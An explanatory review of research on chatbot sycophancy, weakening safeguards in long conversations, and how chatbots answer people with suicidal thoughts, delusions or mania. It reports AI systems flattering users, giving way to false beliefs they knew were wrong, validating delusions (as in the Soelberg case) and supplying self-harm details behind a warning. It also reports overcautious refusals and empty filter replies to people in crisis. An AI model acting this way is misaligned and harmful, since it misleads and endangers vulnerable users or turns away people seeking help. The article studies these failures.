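Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', which suggests that warmth caused most of the increase in errors among the warm models. When the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it, accuracy fell less and less consistently.

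Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that isolating the effect of warmth requires a comparison model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on the original replies, warm versions or versions whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the original replies often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. The researchers attribute this damage to the mismatch between ChatGPT conversations and the factual tests.

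In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples that resembled the tests, and most of the losses shrank or disappeared. But scores on a test of honesty under pressure still fell in all three models after warm training, for instance from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama. All three scored higher with a tone suited to each task than with constant warmth. The rebuttal shows that retraining can explain much of a loss in accuracy, but its results also suggest that constant warmth makes models less honest.

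Warmth and sycophancy may be difficult to separate inside a model. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the patterns of internal activity associated with the two were correlated. When the researchers altered a model's activity to make it less sycophantic, it also became less warm. A developer who removes sycophancy may therefore have to restore some warmth by other means, or accept a chatbot that distressed users find colder.

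### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models differ in how much they flatter users, but none of the evidence suggests that developers have solved the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a test of 102 models, including leading ones available in September 2026, using questions about 30 decisions. Each question revealed which way the user was leaning. On average, every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

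Anthropic reports some progress on its own scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives average scores of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much wider spread among 14 somewhat older models, which wrongly agreed with users in 0.18% to 47.88% of tests.

Sycophantic advice does not always mislead people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 participants, talking to a chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because they learned something. Participants also rated a more sycophantic version as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. But the decisions were about things like investing and sharing money, and the participants were not in crisis. Someone who asks a chatbot whether life is worth living may be less able to allow for its bias.

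### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, the chatbot correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

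One likely reason safeguards weaken in long conversations is the accumulated context. At the start, the model receives the company's instructions and a single message from the user. Hundreds of messages later, the text consists mostly of the user's view of events and the chatbot's sympathetic replies, which makes another sympathetic reply more probable. Maurich Novelli and colleagues propose that this can become a feedback loop, in which the chatbot validates a user's belief and the user then returns with a stronger version of it. This loop could reinforce delusions.

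Length alone does not seem to cause sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed 32,000 tokens of mathematics, science and coding before a question, wrongful agreement fell by 1.45 points. But the same amount of text weakened the influence of a description of the user at the beginning. Safety instructions at the start of a conversation might lose influence in a similar way, although the researchers did not test this.

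A long conversation also gives a safeguard more opportunities to fail. If it failed in 1% of replies, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 replies would be 63%.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured how models hold up under sustained disagreement. They had a language model play a user who held a false belief, refused to give way, and adapted each argument to the chatbot's last reply for up to 25 turns. The chatbot failed if it plainly asserted that belief. The table shows the share of 100 conversations of each type in which the chatbot had failed after 5 and 25 turns.

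| Model | False factual belief, 5 turns | False factual belief, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The factual results include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not know the right answer to begin with. The totals are cumulative, so they can only rise, and their rise does not show that models become more likely to give way with each turn. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 42% of the factual conversations within five turns, but in only 7% of those still going after turn 20. Even so, a five-turn test would have missed many failures.

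The models weakened their position after 44.3% of turns with emotional appeals, about twice the rate for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotion when the model was already starting to give in. The models often still had the right answer when they gave in. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight, although it had identified this as a lie in its written reasoning. None of these conversations involved a suicidal user, so the percentages do not measure how often crisis safeguards fail.

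During role-play, a model following a character's script may treat a user's real disclosure as part of the story. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that playing agreeable characters made some considerably more sycophantic but had little effect on others. The researchers recommend instructing models that play such characters to be supportive but to put accuracy first.

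A chatbot's memory of a user can make it more sycophantic in later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question increased wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, so real memories may have a different effect.

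*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalising replies to people describing personal conflicts increased emotional validation in seven of nine models, but increased acceptance of the user's framing in only three. Remembering a user may therefore make a chatbot more comforting without always making it more likely to accept the user's framing.

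Memory could also help a chatbot respond safely. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was researching ways for ChatGPT to respond appropriately when someone who has expressed suicidal intent in one conversation starts another.

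## How chatbots answer people with suicidal thoughts

When someone tells them about suicidal thoughts, clinicians are trained to ask about the thoughts directly, stay in the conversation, assess how serious and immediate the danger is, help the person keep away from anything they might use to kill themselves, and connect them with people who can help. A chatbot cannot do all of this as a clinician would, but its replies can be judged against the same practices.

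In clinical settings, asking people about suicide does not put the idea in their heads, as many fear it will, and it may even reduce suicidal thoughts, according to research cited by Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, which found that treatments that dealt with suicide explicitly worked better than those that avoided the subject. Staying engaged may help someone get through a suicidal impulse without acting on it. Reducing access to means follows the same reasoning, because an impulse is less dangerous if the person has to wait before acting.

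Suicide risk is hard to assess, even for trained staff. An expert group convened by the American Association of Suicidology separated signs that call for immediate help, such as threatening suicide or looking for a way to do it, from signs that call for contact with a professional, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes this distinction and reports that trained staff often misjudge the danger. Of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services, staff had judged 88% to be at low or no immediate risk when they last saw them. It would be unreasonable to expect a chatbot to predict suicide, but it can still ask questions, listen and direct people to help.

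Researchers have found that chatbots fall short of this guidance in four main ways: they give dangerous information, miss indirect signals, give formulaic replies, or withdraw from the conversation.

### Questions about suicide methods

The World Health Organization advises against describing suicide methods in detail and recommends referring people to crisis services, as Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. Several of them had worked on an earlier study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. For that study, McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 psychiatrists and psychologists to rate the risk that a direct answer would help someone kill themselves. The ratings ranged from very low for questions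 about statistics to very high for requests for instructions.

The team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times in October 2024, according to 404 Media. They then sorted the 9,000 replies into direct answers, which gave specific information, and indirect ones, in which the chatbot refused, deflected or generalised.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered very-high-risk questions. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that on high-risk questions, such as which methods are most lethal, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT directly answered low-risk questions slightly less often, at 73%, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries*. HealthDay reports that the odds of a direct answer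 to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. The chatbots did not directly answer blatant requests for instructions, but otherwise how often they gave direct answers had little to do with clinicians' risk ratings.

The chatbots also erred by being too cautious. Gemini directly answered only a quarter of the very-low-risk questions, and ChatGPT frequently refused to list online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Petrova notes that when ChatGPT did refer people to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number.

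Tests that ask a chatbot to rate a person's risk have found a similar weakness. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini assessed cases of military veterans. The chatbots rated the most acute cases lower than clinicians did, and the least acute cases higher. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

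In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues put the same 30 questions to five newer models. They asked each question 100 times through the website ordinary users see and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. The table gives the share of direct answers to the six very-high-risk and five high-risk questions, averaged across questions.

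| Model | Very high risk, website | Very high risk, API | High risk, website | High risk, API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | 6% | under 1% | 41% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 48% | 61% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 14% | 16% | 85% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 43% | 18% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | under 1% | 17% | 38% | 80% |

Companies often add protections such as system prompts and filters to their websites, which probably explains why most models answered dangerous questions less often there. A teenager who talks to a character in a video game may be using the same model without those protections, unless the game's maker has added its own.

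Newer models are not always more cautious. When McBain and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the API in 2024, it gave no direct answers to the very-high-risk questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also tested through the API, answered them directly 48% of the time.

A direct answer is not necessarily harmful. Some of the high-risk questions ask for facts that appear in public health research, and 67.5% of the direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions came with a referral to crisis services or a mental health professional. Cantor and colleagues did not grade how dangerous each answer was.

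In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) graded how harmful chatbots' replies were. The team, which included psychologists and people who had experienced mental illness, defined six kinds of crisis: acute anxiety, self-harm, suicidal ideation, dangerous risk-taking, thoughts of violence, and problems with drugs or alcohol, including withdrawal. They drew 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets and collected three replies to each from five models of 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o mini then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria the team had written for each kind of crisis.

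Depending on the model, between 0.26% and 2.79% of all replies got the lowest score. These figures understate how often the chatbots failed people in crisis, because 60% of the messages involved no crisis. On self-harm messages, Grok 4 Fast gave a harmful reply 17.5% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 4.8%, GPT-4o mini 2.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 1.9%. GPT-5 nano stayed below 1.2% in every category. Many of Grok's harmful replies opened with a brief warning and then gave the instructions. The researchers consider this especially misleading because the warning makes the reply look responsible.

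The scores are approximate. GPT-4o mini's scores were within one point of the human raters' on 84% of a sample of replies, while the two raters were within one point of each other on 95%. GPT-4o mini also scored its own replies, but it gave them the lowest average of the five models, so there was no obvious bias towards them.

### Signals that users do not spell out

Many people who are thinking about suicide do not say so. To test how chatbots handle messages from such people, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave language models and 16 human therapists short descriptions of people with common mental health symptoms. In one, a user who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York. A therapist would be expected to connect the job loss with the question and ask how the person is doing, but a chatbot that simply lists bridges misses the possible suicide risk. Peart and colleagues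 report that the models replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time on average, compared with 7% for the therapists.

The cases covered a range of symptoms, so these figures are not a failure rate for hidden suicidal thoughts. Peart and colleagues cite other research with a more direct comparison, in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In a study by Wei and colleagues, a simulated user dropped hints that a reader would need to know a particular culture to recognize as suicidal. GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3%, and GPT-5, the newest of the three, in 41.7%.

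Chatbots can fail to recognise a crisis, but they may also be able to detect one and not use that ability when they reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team found that models often gave neutral, factual answers to questions about self-harm even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis.

Some warning signs are apparent only when several remarks are considered together. In June and July 2026, Peart and colleagues tested six models on conversations about everyday matters, such as what to cook or how to answer a friend. In one version, the user mentioned in passing that they were withdrawing from people, could not concentrate, had little appetite, lacked motivation and were sleeping badly. Other versions included signs of psychosis or domestic abuse. The user did not state a plan for suicide in any version.

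The researchers either put all five remarks into the user's 21st message or spread them across the conversation, one in every fifth message. Three mental health support workers from a London service helped write the remarks, and two of them decided how strong a response each conversation needed. The options ranged from gently suggesting support to setting the everyday task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. The table shows how often each model's 21st reply was at least as strong as both workers expected.

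| Model | All five remarks in one message | Remarks spread over the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost as much from the chatbots when the remarks were scattered through a conversation. In eight of the nine scenarios, they wanted more than a gentle suggestion. GPT-5.5 offered at least a gentle suggestion in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks, so it usually detected some sign of distress. Grok 4.3 did so in only 31%, and did not acknowledge the distress in 57%.

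Another Claude model judged the replies and might have favoured Anthropic's models. One of the researchers rescored 80 replies without knowing how the remarks had been presented and agreed closely with the judge, so a large bias seems unlikely. The team suggests that company guidelines may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic instructs Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, but they cannot confirm this from the data. They tested the models through the API, with no system prompt and with reasoning turned off, so the consumer products may do better.

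Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, studied messages in which suicide risk escalates. According to Peart and colleagues, three chatbots intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received all the messages in a single prompt, but in only 50.0% when the same messages arrived over five turns. They did so in 41.7% of cases when they saw each message on its own. The single prompt also told the chatbot to consider everything the user had said, which probably explains part of the higher rate.

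These results help explain how a chatbot can pass a company's safety tests and still disappoint users. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. This is evidence of progress on the kinds of conversation in the test, but weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a student who mentions skipped meals and sleepless nights while asking for help with an essay.

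### Replies by formula

A chatbot can recognise a crisis, avoid dangerous detail and still give a poor reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team found that GPT-4o mini often answered suicidal messages by apologising that it "can't provide the help you need" and giving general advice to see a professional. About 27% of its replies to messages expressing suicidal ideation scored in the middle of the scale, many of them for this reason. The researchers warn that such boilerplate may make people feel dismissed and discourage them from asking for help again. GPT-5 nano gave more specific replies, with regional helpline numbers and simple techniques for calming down.

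*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes a study that sent escalating suicidal messages to 29 general-purpose and mental health chatbots and graded the replies. Most of the chatbots offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them. Other research in the review found chatbots that displayed crisis resources in lower-risk situations but missed more obvious cases of high risk.

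More recent models have the same difficulty turning recognition into help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models from ten developers on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and revised a list of criteria for each conversation, such as naming the right crisis service or taking a specific safety step. A panel of three language models, which the researchers had checked against clinicians, decided whether each reply met the criteria.

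The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%, and often did not detect the crisis at all. Most models were good at avoiding harm but much weaker at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless content and 98.2% of those for not moralising, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation.

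In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians had specified for getting help. The researchers examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, and that 77.0% of the final replies named a crisis line or emergency service. The omissions were mostly details that would have made the advice fit the person's situation. In about a fifth of the longer conversations, however, the model had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of its last reply.

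The models scored about the same whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it or already doing it, although a clinician would respond quite differently at each stage.

The scores partly reflect the length of the replies. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply ran to 747 words, against 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length would move it from first place to seventh. Some of the extra words may be useful, because a safety plan takes space. But someone in acute distress might not read such a long reply, and the benchmark does not test this.

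Another benchmark, *K-Bench* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of the best systems. It covers 33 models in 125 configurations, using 200 multi-turn cases that include suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The leading models scored above 95 on its combined measure of risk while also conversing supportively, but weaker configurations varied widely in how well they explored a user's risk. Giving the models more time to reason did not improve their performance on average. The two benchmarks use different criteria, so their scores are not directly comparable. Together they suggest that the best models of 2026 usually handle an explicit crisis without obvious danger, while a typical model still omits much of what a clinician would want.

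### Withdrawal as people disclose more

Judd and colleagues looked for a less visible failure, in which a chatbot stays polite but stops encouraging the person to talk. The team came from Sentio University, which trains therapists, and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation. They chose OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers have published its training data and code, so other researchers can investigate why it behaves as it does.

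Forty-three therapists and trainees in the United States played five fictional clients in July 2025. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message: a past stay in a psychiatric hospital, a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, a stressful event, past self-injury without suicidal intent, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. The order differed between clients, and the therapists worded each disclosure themselves.

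After each of OLMo's 829 replies, the therapist recorded whether it had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, given a specific resource and invited them to keep talking.

OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone, but it invited them to continue the conversation in only 14% of replies. These invitations became rarer as disclosures accumulated. The researchers estimate that OLMo would invite a person to continue about 5% of the time when they mentioned past self-injury in the first message, but only 0.8% of the time when the same disclosure came seventh.

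In a first message, OLMo acknowledged the risk about 85% of the time after a user disclosed past self-injury, but only 27% of the time after a user disclosed past suicidal thoughts. As the conversation went on, it became more likely to acknowledge the risk but less likely to keep discussing it. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* argues that someone who chose a chatbot to avoid stigma may experience this withdrawal as rejection.

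The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven disclosures. They also note that only one therapist judged each reply, and that therapists playing a role differ from the people most likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis. The study therefore compares OLMo's replies with clinical guidelines and does not measure how those replies affect people.

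Another weakness of the design is that each message added one more risk factor, so disclosures increased with the length of the conversation. OLMo might invite less discussion late in any conversation, whatever the topic. A comparison with equally long conversations without risk factors would show whether the disclosures caused the decline. Either way, a person in crisis would receive fewer invitations to talk as they revealed more, which is the opposite of what clinicians advise.

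### Refusing and answering

A chatbot that answers every question about suicide will sometimes give a person in crisis a detail they needed to attempt it. One that refuses whenever the subject comes up will turn away people who wanted to talk, as well as students, worried parents and anyone looking for a helpline. The wording of a question often does not show which of these people is asking.

Arnaiz-Rodriguez's team put more weight on the danger of answering. They consider even rare harmful replies unacceptable, because such a reply could contribute to a death and these systems have so many users. They recommend that chatbots strictly refuse questions about methods and refer users to suitable help.

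Other researchers think that some chatbots already refuse too much. The review of youth suicide risk cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice, and suggests that developers may have overcorrected towards caution. Cantor and colleagues found that when a user of Grok's website wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok did not give a direct answer in any of 100 attempts. The same model answered every time through the API. The website's protections may have blocked the sort of reply that clinicians would want.

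Automatic filters can also react to the wrong signal. Rein and colleagues found that one of the 25 models they tested returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. Its filter blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given these empty replies full marks.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better instructions could reduce both refusals and faulty replies. They gave eight models, most of them small but including Gemini 3.8 Flash, more than 3,000 social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Phi-4-mini refused or avoided engaging with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%. Five of the other six almost never did. Many replies that did engage had faults such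 as inattention to what the person had written, inaccurate information or too much certainty. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one such fault ranged from 18% to 64%, depending on the model.

The researchers first tried telling the models what kind of disclosure they were reading. The two models that refused most became more willing to engage, but replies to the Reddit posts became significantly riskier in four of the eight models and safer in none. On the two other datasets, Gemma-3-27B gave more inaccurate information, including irrelevant sources of support and unnecessary advice to escalate.

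They then gave the models a protocol they had developed with clinicians. For each of three levels of concern, it sets out how to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person is safe and connect them with support. It also states what the chatbot should not attempt, such as diagnosis or treatment. The protocol significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced refusal in the models that had refused most. When the models received both the protocol and the description of the disclosure, only 2% to 3% of their replies to the Reddit posts had a fault.

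Goel and colleagues conclude that a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request but continue to support the user. It can withhold information about a method, say plainly that it is concerned, ask whether the user is in danger now, and keep talking while it helps them reach someone. This avoids much of the apparent conflict between safety and support, but the chatbot must still recognise when an innocent-looking question about bridges is dangerous.

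Clinicians may not always agree on the best reply. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from Llama 3.2, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. Their ratings often conflicted because some put safety first while others gave more weight to engagement or cultural context. When Rein and colleagues showed models versions of their own replies with a missing source of help added, the models often preferred the originals, and 39.4% of their written explanations included an argument that leaving it out had been right.

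The protocol's success also needs testing under harder conditions. Another language model judged the replies, and a protocol that tells a model what to include will help it score well on a checklist of similar items. The posts were written for other people on social media, and each model replied only once, but a user in crisis may write back many times.

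## How chatbots answer people with delusions or mania

Comforting someone without endorsing a mistaken belief is especially hard when the belief causes the distress, as when a man is frightened because he thinks his neighbours are poisoning him. Mania poses a similar problem. Someone who has barely slept for four nights and plans to sell their house to fund an invention may want praise for the plan, but they need sleep and a doctor.

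### From a hypothesis to clinical records

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. When he returned to the question in August 2025, users, relatives and journalists had sent him many accounts. Most were anecdotes, and he called for systematic research.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case report about a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was agitated, spoke fast and jumped between ideas, which are typical signs of mania. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief and assured her that she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping too little and taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute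 to such an episode.

Researchers then examined clinical records. A Danish team that included Østergaard reviewed notes from a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In a 2026 study at a large academic medical centre, Bergson and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of cases involved a first episode of psychosis. Such records probably miss many cases because clinicians have not routinely asked about chatbots. The records also cannot show how the patients would have fared without a chatbot.

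### The proposed feedback loop

Olisaeloka and colleagues describe how a chatbot might strengthen a delusion. The user starts with ordinary tasks, finds the chatbot helpful and comes to trust it. They then voice an unusual belief, perhaps that news stories contain messages meant for them. The chatbot affirms the belief and elaborates on it, sometimes with invented details. The user takes this as confirmation and becomes more confident. They spend more time talking to the chatbot, sleep less and see fewer people who might disagree. Their next message starts from the stronger belief, and the chatbot elaborates on that.

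There is direct evidence for the first two steps. In chat logs, users voice delusions and chatbots build on them, and chatbots do the same in controlled tests. Earlier research on sycophancy would predict this, since models trained on human preferences often go along with the user.

The evidence that a chatbot's agreement makes users more confident in their beliefs is mostly theoretical. The Decoder describes a formal model in which an idealised user states an opinion, hears the chatbot's response and updates their belief by the standard rules of probability. In an example with invented numbers, the user gives a belief a 1% chance of being true and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the belief is true as if it is false. Each agreement then doubles the odds, so seven of them turn odds of 1 to 99 into 128 to 99, or a probability of 56%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either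 way, its agreement is not evidence for the belief. The calculation shows how a reasonable person could be misled, but not how often this happens.

The evidence that users lose sleep and outside contact comes from case reports and personal accounts. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, reportedly cut off his family on a chatbot's advice after coming to believe he was trapped in a false universe. But sleeplessness and withdrawal can also be early signs of psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that already vulnerable people use chatbots more intensively, which then worsens their condition.

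### Chat logs from people who describe delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group, and the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They used a language model to label the messages for 28 behaviours they had defined. Its labels matched the human raters' majority label 77.9% of the time, so percentages based on them are approximate.

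The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations went on for more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. This correlation does not show that romantic talk kept people chatting.

The researchers confirmed 69 user messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help after 56.4% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, a third and 17%.

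Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral. Interviews can cover what happened outside the chats, though they depend on memory.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same set of logs to test for a feedback loop between user and chatbot. They compared a statistical model of when delusional messages appear, in which the user and the chatbot could influence each other, with a version that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The two-way model fitted the conversations much better.

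The two-way model treats each delusional message as a push towards more of them. After k turns, the remaining push is proportional to β·exp(−λk), where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. Pushes from successive messages add up. The half-life is the number of turns a push takes to lose half its strength.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
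| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user affected the chatbot strongly, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep the delusion going, apparently because it stayed consistent with what it had already written. This suggests that agreeing with the user is only part of the problem. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

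The analysis shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later messages, but not that they cause them. A worsening illness could drive both the chatbot's messages and the user's. All the participants had experienced delusions, so the results may not apply to heavy users who have not.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found 83-year-old Suzanne Eberson Adams and her 56-year-old son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, dead in their home. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had worked in the technology industry until 2021. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts, so his difficulties began years before ChatGPT existed.

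Soelberg posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. He called the chatbot Bobby and considered it his best friend. In the conversations journalists have reported, ChatGPT assured him that he was not insane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". When he suspected that new packaging on a vodka bottle was a sign of poisoning, it replied that this fitted a covert attempt to kill him. It said it believed his story that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents. It also agreed that a restaurant receipt should be checked for hidden messages, and supplied new "evidence" for his beliefs by connecting symbols on the receipt with his mother and a demon.

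First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built it into a world of conspiracies in which he was a warrior with a divine purpose. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings and was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

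The published conversations show that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's fears about his mother. They do not prove the allegation that ChatGPT caused him to kill her, because he might have developed the same fears without it.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

News reports popularised the term "AI psychosis" in 2025, but it is not a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against making it one.

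One objection is that the term implies a cause nobody has established. The chatbot may supply the subject of a delusion that would have developed anyway. People have long had delusions about new technology, and Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* cites radios that listen in and satellites that spy. Dramatic cases are also more likely to reach journalists and medical journals, while nobody has counted the heavy users who come to no apparent harm.

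The word "psychosis" is also a poor fit. Most reported cases involve delusions, typically grandiose ones about a spiritual mission, a sentient AI or a chatbot that returns the user's love. Hallucinations and disorganised thinking are much rarer. People apply the term to mania without psychosis and to intense emotional dependence too, which need different treatment.

Psychiatrists can often describe these cases with existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder or a relapse of an earlier illness, and record chatbot use as a contributing factor. A new label could add stigma and change how people interpret their own experiences, especially if they first see the label online.

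However, a recognised category could help clinicians spot cases, give researchers a common definition and put pressure on companies. Au Yeung and colleagues also think it is new for a technology to help build a delusion. The closest existing idea is *folie à deux*, in which two people come to share a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues use "AI-associated psychosis" to avoid implying a cause, and note that other researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions", which seems to fit the reported cases better. Whatever the problem is called, clinicians can ask new patients about chatbot use, as they already do about drugs.

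### What a good reply does

Clinicians try to acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the belief, which is called non-collusive empathy. A good reply to the man who fears poisoning might say that this sounds terrifying, that the chatbot has seen no evidence of poisoning, and that going without sleep can make fears feel more certain. It could ask whether he feels safe and who could be with him tonight, and encourage him to contact a doctor, but it would not offer to examine his food packaging for clues.

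Flatly contradicting a delusion often fails, because the person may become defensive and stop listening. The chatbot can focus on the person's fear, sleep and safety instead of arguing about the belief. If someone shows signs of mania, it could acknowledge their excitement but suggest postponing any big decision and seeking medical help soon.

### "Lost in Delusion"

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots meet this standard. To separate the effect of a delusion from that of distress, it used two matched versions of each conversation. The same user was equally distressed in both but delusional in only one.

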